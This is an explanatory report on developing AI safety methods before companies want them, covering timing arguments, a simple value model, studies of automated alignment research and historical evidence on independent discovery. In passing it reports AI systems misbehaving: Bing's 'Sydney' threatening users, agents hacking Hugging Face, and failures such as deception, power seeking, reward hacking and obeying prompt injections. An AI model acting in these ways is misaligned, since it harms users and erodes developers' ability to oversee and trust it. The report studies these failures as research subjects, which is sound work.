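# Developing AI safety methods early so that industry adopts them later

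## What does it mean to develop safety methods before industry wants them?

Some researchers develop AI safety methods before any company has a commercial reason to pay for them, expecting companies to adopt them later. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, says it prototyped a way for AI developers to tie their planned safeguards to their models' measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy, the earliest from September 2023.

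Early development here means working on a safety method before companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. The people who do this work hope for uptake, which means that a company regularly uses the method when it trains, tests or releases its models. Citations and praise from a chief executive don't count as uptake. According to METR, the idea came first and the policies followed. It is much harder to establish whether the companies would have written similar policies without METR, and whether the policies have made anybody safer.

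### The five claims behind the strategy

The case for early development needs five claims to hold at once:

1. Companies will come to need the method.
2. Companies do not yet have a reason to build it.
3. Others can build a useful version now.
4. Companies will take it up.
5. Their use of it will reduce harm.

Developing a safety method early can waste effort, even if the research is good, because the danger may never come or AI systems may turn out different from the ones the developers had in mind. The forum post *Reshaping the AI Industry* predicts that safety techniques for neural networks will be messy and need retuning for each new model design. Such a technique may be outdated by the time a company wants it.

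If companies already have a reason to build a safety method, their own staff would soon have built it, so the early work is replaceable. For this reason, the forum post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) puts the counterfactual impact of commercially useful safety work, meaning the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, at roughly zero. The post calls its model simplified, and companies that would have built a method anyway might have taken much longer to do so.

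Building a useful version early may also be impossible, because the problem does not yet appear in any system that researchers can study. Researchers at Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models), wrote that so much earlier safety research had been narrow or speculative because general and highly capable AI had not been available to study. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a history of safety research at the leading companies, quotes the passage. This is less of an obstacle for some methods. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that academics can improve techniques for understanding a model's internal workings without access to the largest models.

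A company must also decide to use the method. *Reshaping the AI Industry* asks the reader to imagine a trick that solves the whole problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but adds 10% to the computing needed for training or is a bit awkward to implement. The post's author is not confident that the industry would adopt it. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky describes one answer, which is to make the measures so cheap and practical that other companies can use them and still compete. Karnofsky advises Anthropic on risks from advanced AI, and his wife is its president.

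The last claim can fail in a worse way than the rest, because a method that companies adopt may do harm. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues that safety researchers at the leading companies developed the training techniques that turned language models into usable chatbots, and that ChatGPT's success then drew many billions of dollars into AI. On his account, companies adopted the methods, and this sped up the technology the methods were supposed to make safe. He does not claim to be confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, but he argues that the researchers produced the opposite of what they said they wanted.

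The strategy assumes that companies will not build a safety method now but will adopt it later. These claims are in tension, because whatever keeps companies from building the method may also keep them from using it. Supporters of the strategy therefore need to say what will change to make adoption possible. The method might become cheaper, a law might require it, customers might start to ask for it, or a visible failure might alarm people.

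### Why companies buy too little safety, and why they buy some

A company that sells an AI model does not pay for most of the damage the model may do to people who never bought it. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that victims of AI-made intimate images created without their consent bear the psychological and social harm. According to the report, incentives to prevent harm are weakest where it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) adds that buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot reward the safer one. It also notes that a large enough disaster would cost more than a company or its insurer could pay. The threat of a lawsuit therefore stops growing once the potential damage exceeds what they could pay.

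Competition can make this worse. Askell and colleagues describe a market in which the first company to release a new kind of system gains the most. A company that cuts its testing moves faster and is more likely to come first, which lowers its rivals' chances and gives them a reason to cut testing too. In the end each company is in about the same position as if nobody had cut testing, but all the products are riskier. The argument requires at least a moderate advantage in coming first, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers may do better in many markets.

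Karnofsky doubts that a trap of this sort explains much about AI. He told 80,000 Hours that many of the people in the race do not believe in the risks, or perhaps do not care about them, and would not slow down even if everybody else did. The disagreement matters to early developers of safety methods because a company that would like to be safer but fears falling behind may welcome a method that takes little time or money, while a company that sees no danger will want the method only if it brings some other benefit.

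Safety research is also expensive at the start and easy to copy afterwards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI companies, concludes that companies therefore probably do too little exploratory safety research, since rivals can benefit from discoveries without paying for them. Delaney and colleagues think some companies may keep their findings secret when a technique makes models both safer and more capable, which would leave rivals' models no safer.

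Competition can lead firms to invest more in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market with one language model provider and several competing firms that build products on its model. The provider may invest too little because it does not collect the full value that its safety work creates. The product firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because they compete with one another, but this may still be less than the public would want.

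Companies have selfish reasons to pay for some safety work, which Delaney and colleagues sort into three kinds. The first is reputation. A good one attracts customers and skilled staff, and a bad incident drives them away. Microsoft's reputation suffered when an early version of its Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. The second is regulation, which may require safety work or lead companies to do it in the hope of shaping the rules. The third is that some safety research improves the product, because customers want a model that does what they ask. Askell and colleagues also cite legal liability and the consciences of the people who work at these companies.

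Published research fits these motives fairly well. Delaney and colleagues found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better use of human feedback in training, which improves products quickly. None was about the risks of many AI systems interacting or about controlling a model that its own developer does not trust. The count leaves out unpublished work, and the market has changed since then. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* dates a sharp rise in commercial interest to the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Companies may routinely pay for work in 2026 that none would have paid for in 2024.

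### Four kinds of method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people judging a model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two. Developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the first by trial and error to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, as Delaney and colleagues note, and it also made models much more helpful. A known weakness is that people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand, so the method may stop working as models become more capable than their judges. Researchers have proposed remedies such as using AI systems as judges or having two AI systems argue before a human judge.

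Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers can test for dangerous capabilities, for example whether a model can help design a biological weapon or copy itself to a new server. They can also test whether the model would use such abilities for ends its users did not intend. The results depend on the set-up, since a model can do more with internet access than without it. Developers can run evaluations during training, before release and afterwards, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Under policies of the kind METR prototyped, developers commit in advance to how they will act on the results.

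Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Anyone with a copy of a model can read the billions of numbers that make it up, but can't tell just by reading them what the model has learned or why it gives a particular answer. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers located internal features of a language model that corresponded to concepts such as deception and unsafe code. Turning some of these features up or down changed the model's behaviour. The experimenters claimed only that this might plausibly become useful for safety. The larger hope is to detect a model that behaves well in tests for bad reasons, which can't be done with certainty by examining its answers alone.

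A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. Some developers call theirs a constitution. Karnofsky separates getting a model to behave as its developer intends from deciding what to intend, and a specification deals with the second. Those decisions include whether a model should simply follow instructions or try to bring about good outcomes, how it should weigh what a user wants now against the user's long-term interests, and whether it should report another AI system that misbehaves. A developer can also use the specification in training, by having an AI system grade outputs against the written principles.

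### What early work can change

If a company uses a method that somebody developed early, it may have adopted the method sooner than it otherwise would have. The time gained is the lead, and its value depends on what happens during those months or years.

Another possibility is that the company uses a better method, or at least a different one. For example, Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. A demanding test from an outsider could change the standard even if it did not make testing start any sooner. The change may last through path dependence, in which an early choice affects which option prevails later, even after the reasons for that choice have gone.

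The remaining possibility is that the early work changed nothing, because someone else would have done the same work at about the same time. From the outside this looks exactly like success, with a paper, then a product that uses the technique, and perhaps a citation. How replaceable the work was depends on how soon a substitute would have come and how similar it would have been.

Companies can also adopt a method without lowering the risk it was meant to reduce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of the measures' long-term effectiveness is limited. A company might run an evaluation before every release and never delay a release because of the result. Using outside testers doesn't guarantee that results will be acted on, and Delaney and colleagues point out that testers chosen and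 paid by the companies have a reason to be lenient, as financial auditors sometimes do. RLHF spread through the whole industry, but according to Karnofsky, some people take that success as proof that it was a commercial innovation and had little to do with safety.

People who develop safety methods early can work outside AI companies or on the companies' safety teams. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. RLHF for language models came largely from staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. A safety team can count as an early developer if its employer pays for the work because it believes the work matters, rather than for profit, but outsiders can seldom tell what the employer's motive was. Ngo says very little distinguishes OpenAI's RLHF work from what a far-sighted person trying to make AI more capable would have done.

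The setting also changes what the work should be compared with. For an outside group, the alternative is a company that would have had to develop the method itself or do without, while for a safety team it may be the same company with different people in the same jobs. Ngo adds that researchers at the leading companies often defended their work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway, when that person was most likely another safety-minded researcher at a rival company who was making the same defence.

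## When is early work worth more than the same work done later?

A researcher who builds a safety method in 2026 could often have waited until 2028, with better tools and a clearer idea of what companies needed. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord explains when such a delay helps and when it hurts. His essay is about threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, with AI as the main example. He gives one reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness, and four reasons to start early: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth.

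### Ord's five considerations

Nearsightedness means that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the biggest danger, that another part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that regulation was the better route. Researchers who bet early on debate between AI systems, or on breaking hard questions into easier ones, ran the same risk. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

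Course setting, which means changing direction, is worth more the sooner it happens. Suppose safety researchers all rely on an honesty test that a dishonest model can pass. Exposing the flaw in the first year saves them several years of misleading results, much more than exposing it in the fifth.

Self-improvement, in Ord's sense, is any lasting gain in ability that takes little to maintain, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. For a safety group, it might be software for running evaluations that it can reuse on every new model.

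Growth comes from work that brings in more people or money. Ord thought that one early hour spent recruiting others could very well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT language model, GPT-1, and about six times as many by 2025. Technical research can also help a field grow. A reader of the Global Priorities Project's forum copy of Ord's essay replied that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk.

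Serial depth matters when each step of a project has to wait for the one before, as each floor of a skyscraper does. Adding people at the end then cannot make up for a late start. In 2023, for example, Burns and colleagues studied how well a weak model can train a stronger one, and scored the training by how much of the stronger model's ability it brought out. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to raise that score in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents needed only five days, but they could not have begun before someone posed the problem and defined the score. Ord was less sure of serial depth than of his other considerations, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

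Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until afterwards. He made exceptions for early technical research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns the subject academic respect or helps to raise money. At the time, the median expert in a survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The decade he meant ended in 2024, so under his schedule people should now do much more direct technical work than when he wrote.

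Ord's readers also disagreed about whether being early makes a contribution larger. One argued that in a growing field, an early researcher does a larger share of the total work. Another answered that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel out unless the early work causes more work later. The first paper on a method is worth little if ten other people were about to write it, but a great deal if it drew those ten into the field.

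### A simple model of the lead

Ord's essay compares kinds of work and does not put a value on a single project. The model below, which is this report's own illustration, does so for one safety method. Its terms are:

- N, the date when the method is first needed
- A, the date when companies alone would use it
- E, the date when companies use it thanks to early work
- b, the benefit per year of use
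- p, the chance of uptake
- q, the yearly gain from having a better version than companies would have built
- D, the number of years that better version lasts
- c, the cost of the early work, including other work forgone

The value of the early work is then

V = p[b·max(0, A − max(E, N)) + q·D] − c

The lead is A − E, but a method can't prevent harm before the harm begins. The formula therefore counts from E or N, whichever is later, to A. If A comes before that starting point, this part of the value is zero. The term q·D represents path dependence, which here means the lasting benefit of a better version. Both benefits depend on uptake, but the early developers incur c whether or not anyone adopts the method.

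In this example, b = 10, p = 0.5, q = 1 and D = 4, with benefit measured in any unit. The need arises at the start of 2027 (N = 2027.0), and early work brings the method into use in mid-2026 (E = 2026.5). Without that work, companies would have started using the method in mid-2028 (A = 2028.5). The lead is two years, but only the 1.5 years after the need arises count. The value of the early work is therefore 0.5 × (10 × 1.5 + 1 × 4) − c, or 9.5 − c.

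Suppose companies would have used the method by themselves in late 2026 (A = 2026.8). The early developers still brought its use forward by about three and a half months, but this lead adds no benefit because companies would have had the method before anybody needed it. The only benefit left is the better version, so V = 2 − c. A difference of 20 months in A therefore cuts the benefit by almost four-fifths, and outsiders can only estimate A.

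The same formula can compare an early start with a late one. When A = 2028.5, a group loses no benefit by bringing the method into use at the start of 2027 instead of mid-2026, but a delay until mid-2027 reduces the benefit from 9.5 to 7. Waiting until mid-2027 is better only if it cuts the cost by more than 2.5 or improves the method enough to make up the difference.

Nearsightedness lowers p and b, because the method may turn out to address the wrong problem. Course setting can raise q and D, and serial depth limits how late a group can start and still finish by N. The formula leaves out self-improvement and growth, since they mostly benefit other projects. As a result, a project that trains five good researchers but produces a method no company wants would score −c, which is too low.

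The formula also treats the dates as known and every year of use as equally valuable, but a month of protection just after a dangerous AI model appears may be worth more than a year of protection later. The formula has no separate term for harm, so b could be negative if a method speeds up dangerous development, as Ngo thinks RLHF may have done. A longer lead would then make things worse.

### Waiting for AI systems to do the research

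The strongest current argument for waiting is that c may soon collapse. On this view, AI systems will be able to do a lot of safety research shortly before the most dangerous systems arrive, so what people do today will hardly matter. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, reports the claim that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time" and that present work is marginal. The post expresses scepticism about the claim but acknowledges some logic in it.

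*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes a rough estimate of how much AI could speed up safety research, by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research. He imagines, "quite optimistically", one year in which AI makes the research three times as fast and another in which it makes it ten times as fast. Even if delays and other difficulties wasted half the benefit, researchers would gain about six years' worth of work. A project that takes people a year now would be a poor use of their time if AI agents could later do it in a month.

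Anthropic published the best evidence so far in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave the job of reducing ten alignment failures, meaning ways in which a model behaves badly by its developers' standards, to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The ten were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise
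- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting the measure of a goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure, training a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agent could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the benchmarks' data. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced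 the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. It combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left any one benchmark unimproved. It reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

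For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, and the average was 2.5 years. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted a plan and could not improve it after seeing results, while the agents revised theirs many times. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

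Press coverage could make the difference between Claude's work and human work look larger. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* reported that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human work closed 20%. The 20% is the average of six human proposals. According to Anthropic, Claude's method did 20% better than the best of them.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. The saving is smaller than those rates suggest because the agents worked in teams and for longer. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips for training, while one human idea would cost at most $1,200. But only the agents tested any methods for that money, and they tested many.

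The methods held up fairly well outside the benchmarks the agents had worked on. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the original model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that uses newly generated scenarios and multi-turn conversations. But instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The samples were too small for the researchers' check to reject drops of that size.

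In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its methods, so this was a weaker test than an unseen benchmark. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

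Wen and colleagues had a less encouraging result with their weak-to-strong agents, which ran on an older Claude model. On their scale, 0 means the strong model learned to do no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and nine agents reached 0.97 in five. When the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) also notes that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code.

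These studies make it hard to justify a year of human work on a new training recipe for a known failure that has good benchmarks. They provide much less evidence about other safety research. Chen and colleagues also released their study under a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better.

### What somebody still has to do first

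People chose the ten failures and decided how to measure them before the agents started. Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. They also showed that a method developed against too narrow a measure can fail on related tests. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but on two related benchmarks the team had not seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. If a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve.

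Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, an early developer should spend less time on methods and more on tests. A good test takes time to build, and automated researchers can use it as soon as they are capable enough. Building one early is what Ord calls course setting, and it also provides the first step in research that must be done in sequence.

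It is less clear that people need to suggest which methods to try. Wen and colleagues found that their agents did much better when each began with a different research direction. In the later study, Chen and colleagues gave agents the human researchers' ideas as starting points, which made no measurable difference. Agents may need less help with ideas as they improve, although open-ended research still seems difficult for them. Clubic reports on a study co-written by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, in which agents gave up promising leads too early and neglected outside feedback. The study covered only two papers.

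Checking the results of automated research may be the hardest part. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such research could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers cannot put an advanced model in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the real danger, and people are often bad at such judgments.

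Somebody must also combine the evidence. If two tests each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model and their errors are independent, both will pass it only 1% of the time. If they share a flaw, the chance may still be 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared flaws to be more common in automated research, because the agents have the same training and often the same underlying model. They also expect the remaining errors to be harder to find, since developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of.

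Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful about part of the problem. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging, and that automated experiments could help with the rest. He worries more about conceptual research, because people can often check it only by thinking about it. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose a task where benchmarks show whether a fix works, so their success does not answer Bowkis and colleagues' objection.

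Using more AI systems as reviewers does not obviously solve this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI review cannot replace human understanding unless someone proves it adequate. Early work that helps people understand and check automated research would therefore keep its value even if new methods took almost no effort to develop.

AI may also speed up capabilities research before safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores ten research areas on how easily AI could accelerate them. The five capabilities areas average 6.45 out of 10 and the five safety areas 5.21, mainly because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. The forecast rests on about a week's thought and partly on ratings by AI models, and its author asks readers not to give it much weight. If it is roughly right, N could arrive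 before AI makes safety research much easier. The post recommends that people build benchmarks and write detailed research proposals now, and leave engineering-heavy projects for later.

Greenblatt's allowance for delays supports the same conclusion, because even capable agents need time to become useful in real projects. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* therefore recommends building the infrastructure for them now. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* says that current AI can already take over many processes that people have designed, even if it cannot yet choose its own research well.

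Some people go further and defend theoretical work that nobody could finish in time. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even an incomplete line of research gives later AI research agents something to continue and leaves less to their judgment. Replies to the post object that the time could go to more urgent work and that a half-finished bad idea might mislead the agents. Another reply notes that a company's leaders would have to let their agents pursue the idea. The work would therefore still depend on persuading research leaders to adopt it.

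People who argue for waiting tend to overlook that cheap AI research also changes A. If outsiders can build a method for a few thousand dollars, so can a company, and it may do so for a weaker commercial reason than before. A then moves earlier, the lead shrinks, and more of the value of early work depends on q·D. Companies might still neglect a method that is cheap to build but expensive to use.

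### Short and long timelines

If dangerous AI is expected within a few years (short timelines) rather than decades from now (long timelines), N comes earlier. Suppose the need had already arisen at the start of 2026, and companies would act on their own in mid-2027. A method in use by mid-2026 would be six months late, but all twelve months of its lead over the companies would count. With the other numbers as before, V = 7 − c, and each further month of delay loses about 0.4. Waiting for cheaper research could then easily lose more than it saves.

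Short timelines do not make every early project worthwhile, however. Alarmed companies with plenty of AI labour may adopt a method almost as soon as they need it, so starting early may gain little or no useful lead. A group that needs three years may finish too late. In a share-sale filing that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #193* (2026), Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence about dates, but it is a reason to doubt that a three-year project will finish in time.

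With long timelines, the same project can usually wait. If N moves to 2035 and A to mid-2036, a method in use since mid-2026 has a ten-year lead, but only the last year and a half counts. If the improved version is out of date by then, V = 7.5 − c. A group that brought the method into use at the start of 2035 would get at least the same benefit, and would have better tools and information after waiting eight and a half years. But long timelines give work that trains researchers or sets the direction of a field more time to produce benefits.

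Nobody knows which of these cases is real. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, and because it prepares for the period when society is least ready. But he rejected the advice that everybody should work only on projects that produce results soon, and argued for a mixture. For safety methods, that means some people finish what companies may need within a year or two, while others work on tests and ideas that would still be useful in 2035.

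## How can one tell whether companies would have done it anyway?

When a company adopts a safety method that somebody else developed early, a sceptic can always say the company would have done the work anyway. Nobody can test that claim until the sceptic specifies when the company would have done the work, who would have done it and what they would have built.

### When, by whom and in what form

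Suppose an outside group publishes a test for whether a model hides its abilities, and a company starts running it before every release. If the company's own staff would have built the same test at the same time without the group, this is full replacement, and the early work cost c and gained nothing.

The company might instead have built the same test two years later. In this case, called delay, the value of the early work depends on how much of those two years falls after the need arises. Or the company might have replaced the test with an easier one built at the same time. The lead would then be zero, but the early work could still be worth q·D if the harder test became the standard. The company could also have ended up with a test that was both worse and later.

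It matters who else would have done the work, because it may have been another safety group rather than a company. Suppose five safety groups are each ready to write the same test for a company. Any one of them could do something else without much loss, but if all five did, the company might go without a test for years. A donor deciding whether to fund one group should therefore ask what the other four would do without it, but judging early development as a strategy requires asking what companies would have done without all five.

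People have confused these questions in the history of science too. The sociologist Robert Merton criticised the argument that when several scientists make the same discovery, all but one of them are superfluous (*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, 1963). He replied that having several people work on a problem makes it more likely to be solved, and that a discovery is harder to overlook when several people announce it.

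What companies would have done instead may also look quite unlike the original method. One writer has imagined a world in which nobody worried about advanced AI before it arrived. Companies in the story sell blunt language models and add usage limits, audit logs and dashboards after things go wrong. They eventually train models on human preferences too, but sell the result as "variance control". The writer stresses that the story is not evidence, but it describes a possibility that "they would have done it anyway" leaves out, which is that companies do something about safety, but late and with different aims.

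### What the history of discovery suggests about delay

Newton and Leibniz both claimed to have invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection. Bikard, who studies innovation, calls these "idea twins". Another of Bikard's examples is the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray claimed in letters that reached the US Patent Office on the same day. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of almost 150 such cases.

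Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, went much further and proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", meaning discoveries that several people make independently. On this view, a discovery that only one person makes is the exception that needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, the physicist Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Merton also pointed out that scientists worry a lot about being first. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains the argument, they worry because they expect someone else to make the same discovery soon, so a discovery that seems unique may be one that others would also have made if its publication had not led them to stop working on it.

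Merton thought that individuals make a difference. He argued that others would eventually repeat a genius's discoveries, but that it would take many people to do so. In his 1963 paper he also warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. If funders support only one team to avoid duplication, a solution that looked inevitable may not come for a long time.

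Later researchers tried to count. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews their results, which suggest that twins are rare:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. Only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that the typical project was half finished, which implies a risk of about 2.5% per project.
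- In structural biology, researchers deposit the shape of a protein in a shared database before they publish it, so races show up even when the loser never announces a result. Between 1999 and 2017, about 2.9% of proteins had more than one team.
- The US patent office issued 1,329 decisions between 1998 and 2014 in disputes over who had invented something first. Clancy compares them with some 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

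Clancy then asks how long the world would wait for a discovery if the first discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of making it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody makes it within 20 years. But ideas that look important attract more people. In one dataset, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10%, the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy chose the 10% figure as an illustration and did not measure it.

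By the same arithmetic, the median delay before somebody else makes the discovery is 23 to 34 years if the yearly chance is 2–3%, and about six and a half years if it is 10%. These figures assume that the yearly chance stays constant, which is unlikely in AI safety, because the number of people in the field has grown quickly and a company that suddenly needs a method can put a whole team on it.

Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being lost are those that turn out to be important when few people expected them to be. People who develop safety methods early say they work on such ideas. Suppose the chance that somebody else builds a method is 3% a year before companies need it and 50% a year afterwards. If a group builds it five years before the need arises, there is an 86% chance that nobody else would have had it ready in time. Once the need arose, though, companies would have had a 50%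 chance of catching up within a year. The group could truthfully claim a lead of about six years, but only about one year of that lead, after the need arose, prevented any harm.

Wars offer some evidence about the form a substitute takes, because they cut groups of scientists off from one another. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. Judging by paper titles, the two sides' research topics also grew further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians did a lot of work on a type of problem that the American mathematician Persi Diaconis had failed to solve for 20 years, despite asking everyone in America who might know the answer. Separate groups can therefore go decades without making each other's discoveries, though Clancy found little sign that American mathematics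 improved dramatically once the Soviet results arrived. The most important results may have reached America earlier, or Americans may have found them independently.

### Why published twins are a biased sample

The gap between twins is a poor measure of the typical delay, because it is short partly as a result of how people find twins. Bikard built his collection with a program that searches for two papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets. It found 10,927 pairs in a medical database of 29.3 million papers. Clancy explains that each paper needed at least five citations, and that the program had to be able to read at least three papers that cited both. Obscure twins therefore had little chance of being included. The pairs it found had usually appeared close together, often back to back in the same issue of a journal.

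A collection of twin discoveries leaves out the researcher who would have made the same discovery eight years later, because she reads the first paper and works on something else. Such collections therefore make substitutes look quicker than they would usually be. They also make substitutes look rarer, since most people who would have done the work never had to. Even if only one group has published a method, others might have been able to develop it.

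In London Business School's *What makes your ideas succeed?*, Bikard describes the related problem that opportunities no one takes go unobserved. A list of twin discoveries would not include a safety method that no one thought of, or the harm it might have prevented.

Deciding what counts as a twin is also hard. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics faulted the 1922 list for being vague about this. Two tests for dangerous capabilities may have almost the same title but flag different models. Even a close match, such as the near-simultaneous papers on sparse autoencoders (a tool for finding concepts inside a model), is weak evidence if both teams learned from the same people.

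### Five kinds of evidence

The most familiar evidence that work was replaceable is that independent groups reached the same result. Besides the biases above, another problem with this evidence is that groups are often called independent only because they did not share a draft. If both groups took the problem from the same early paper, their agreement shows that the paper had influence, but not what would have happened without it.

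Companies with no ties to the early developers are a better test of whether commercial incentives alone would have been enough. One developer who puts AI models into hospital radiology clinics has described having to build extra models to flag unusual images and check that a scan shows the right part of the body. Clinics need models that work, so companies pay for this kind of safety without thinking about catastrophe. The example is much weaker evidence about whether they would pay to find out if a model deceives its developers. Ties can also be hard to rule out, since staff at a company that never hired a safety researcher may still have read the safety papers.

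Timing is useful evidence when a company adopts a method long before customers, laws or rivals give it a reason to, because existing commercial need can't explain the decision. An expected need still might, and outsiders seldom know what the company expected. Adoption soon after the need arises is harder to interpret, because the company may have been about to build the method itself, or may have moved fast only because the method already existed. Telling these apart requires knowing how long the company usually takes to build something comparable from scratch.

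Participants know things that outsiders cannot reconstruct, such as which alternatives a team considered and who argued for the method, but they are poor judges of their own importance. Merton and a colleague found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud was interested in who had an idea first, although his biographer Ernest Jones wrote that he never was. In 1909 Freud told an American audience that Josef Breuer deserved the credit for creating psychoanalysis, but in 1914 he withdrew most of that credit. AI safety researchers may want credit for a method's benefits but no blame for its harms, and this tension also affects the dispute over whether RLHF brought about ChatGPT. An account is most useful when it goes against the speaker's interest or was written down before the outcome was known.

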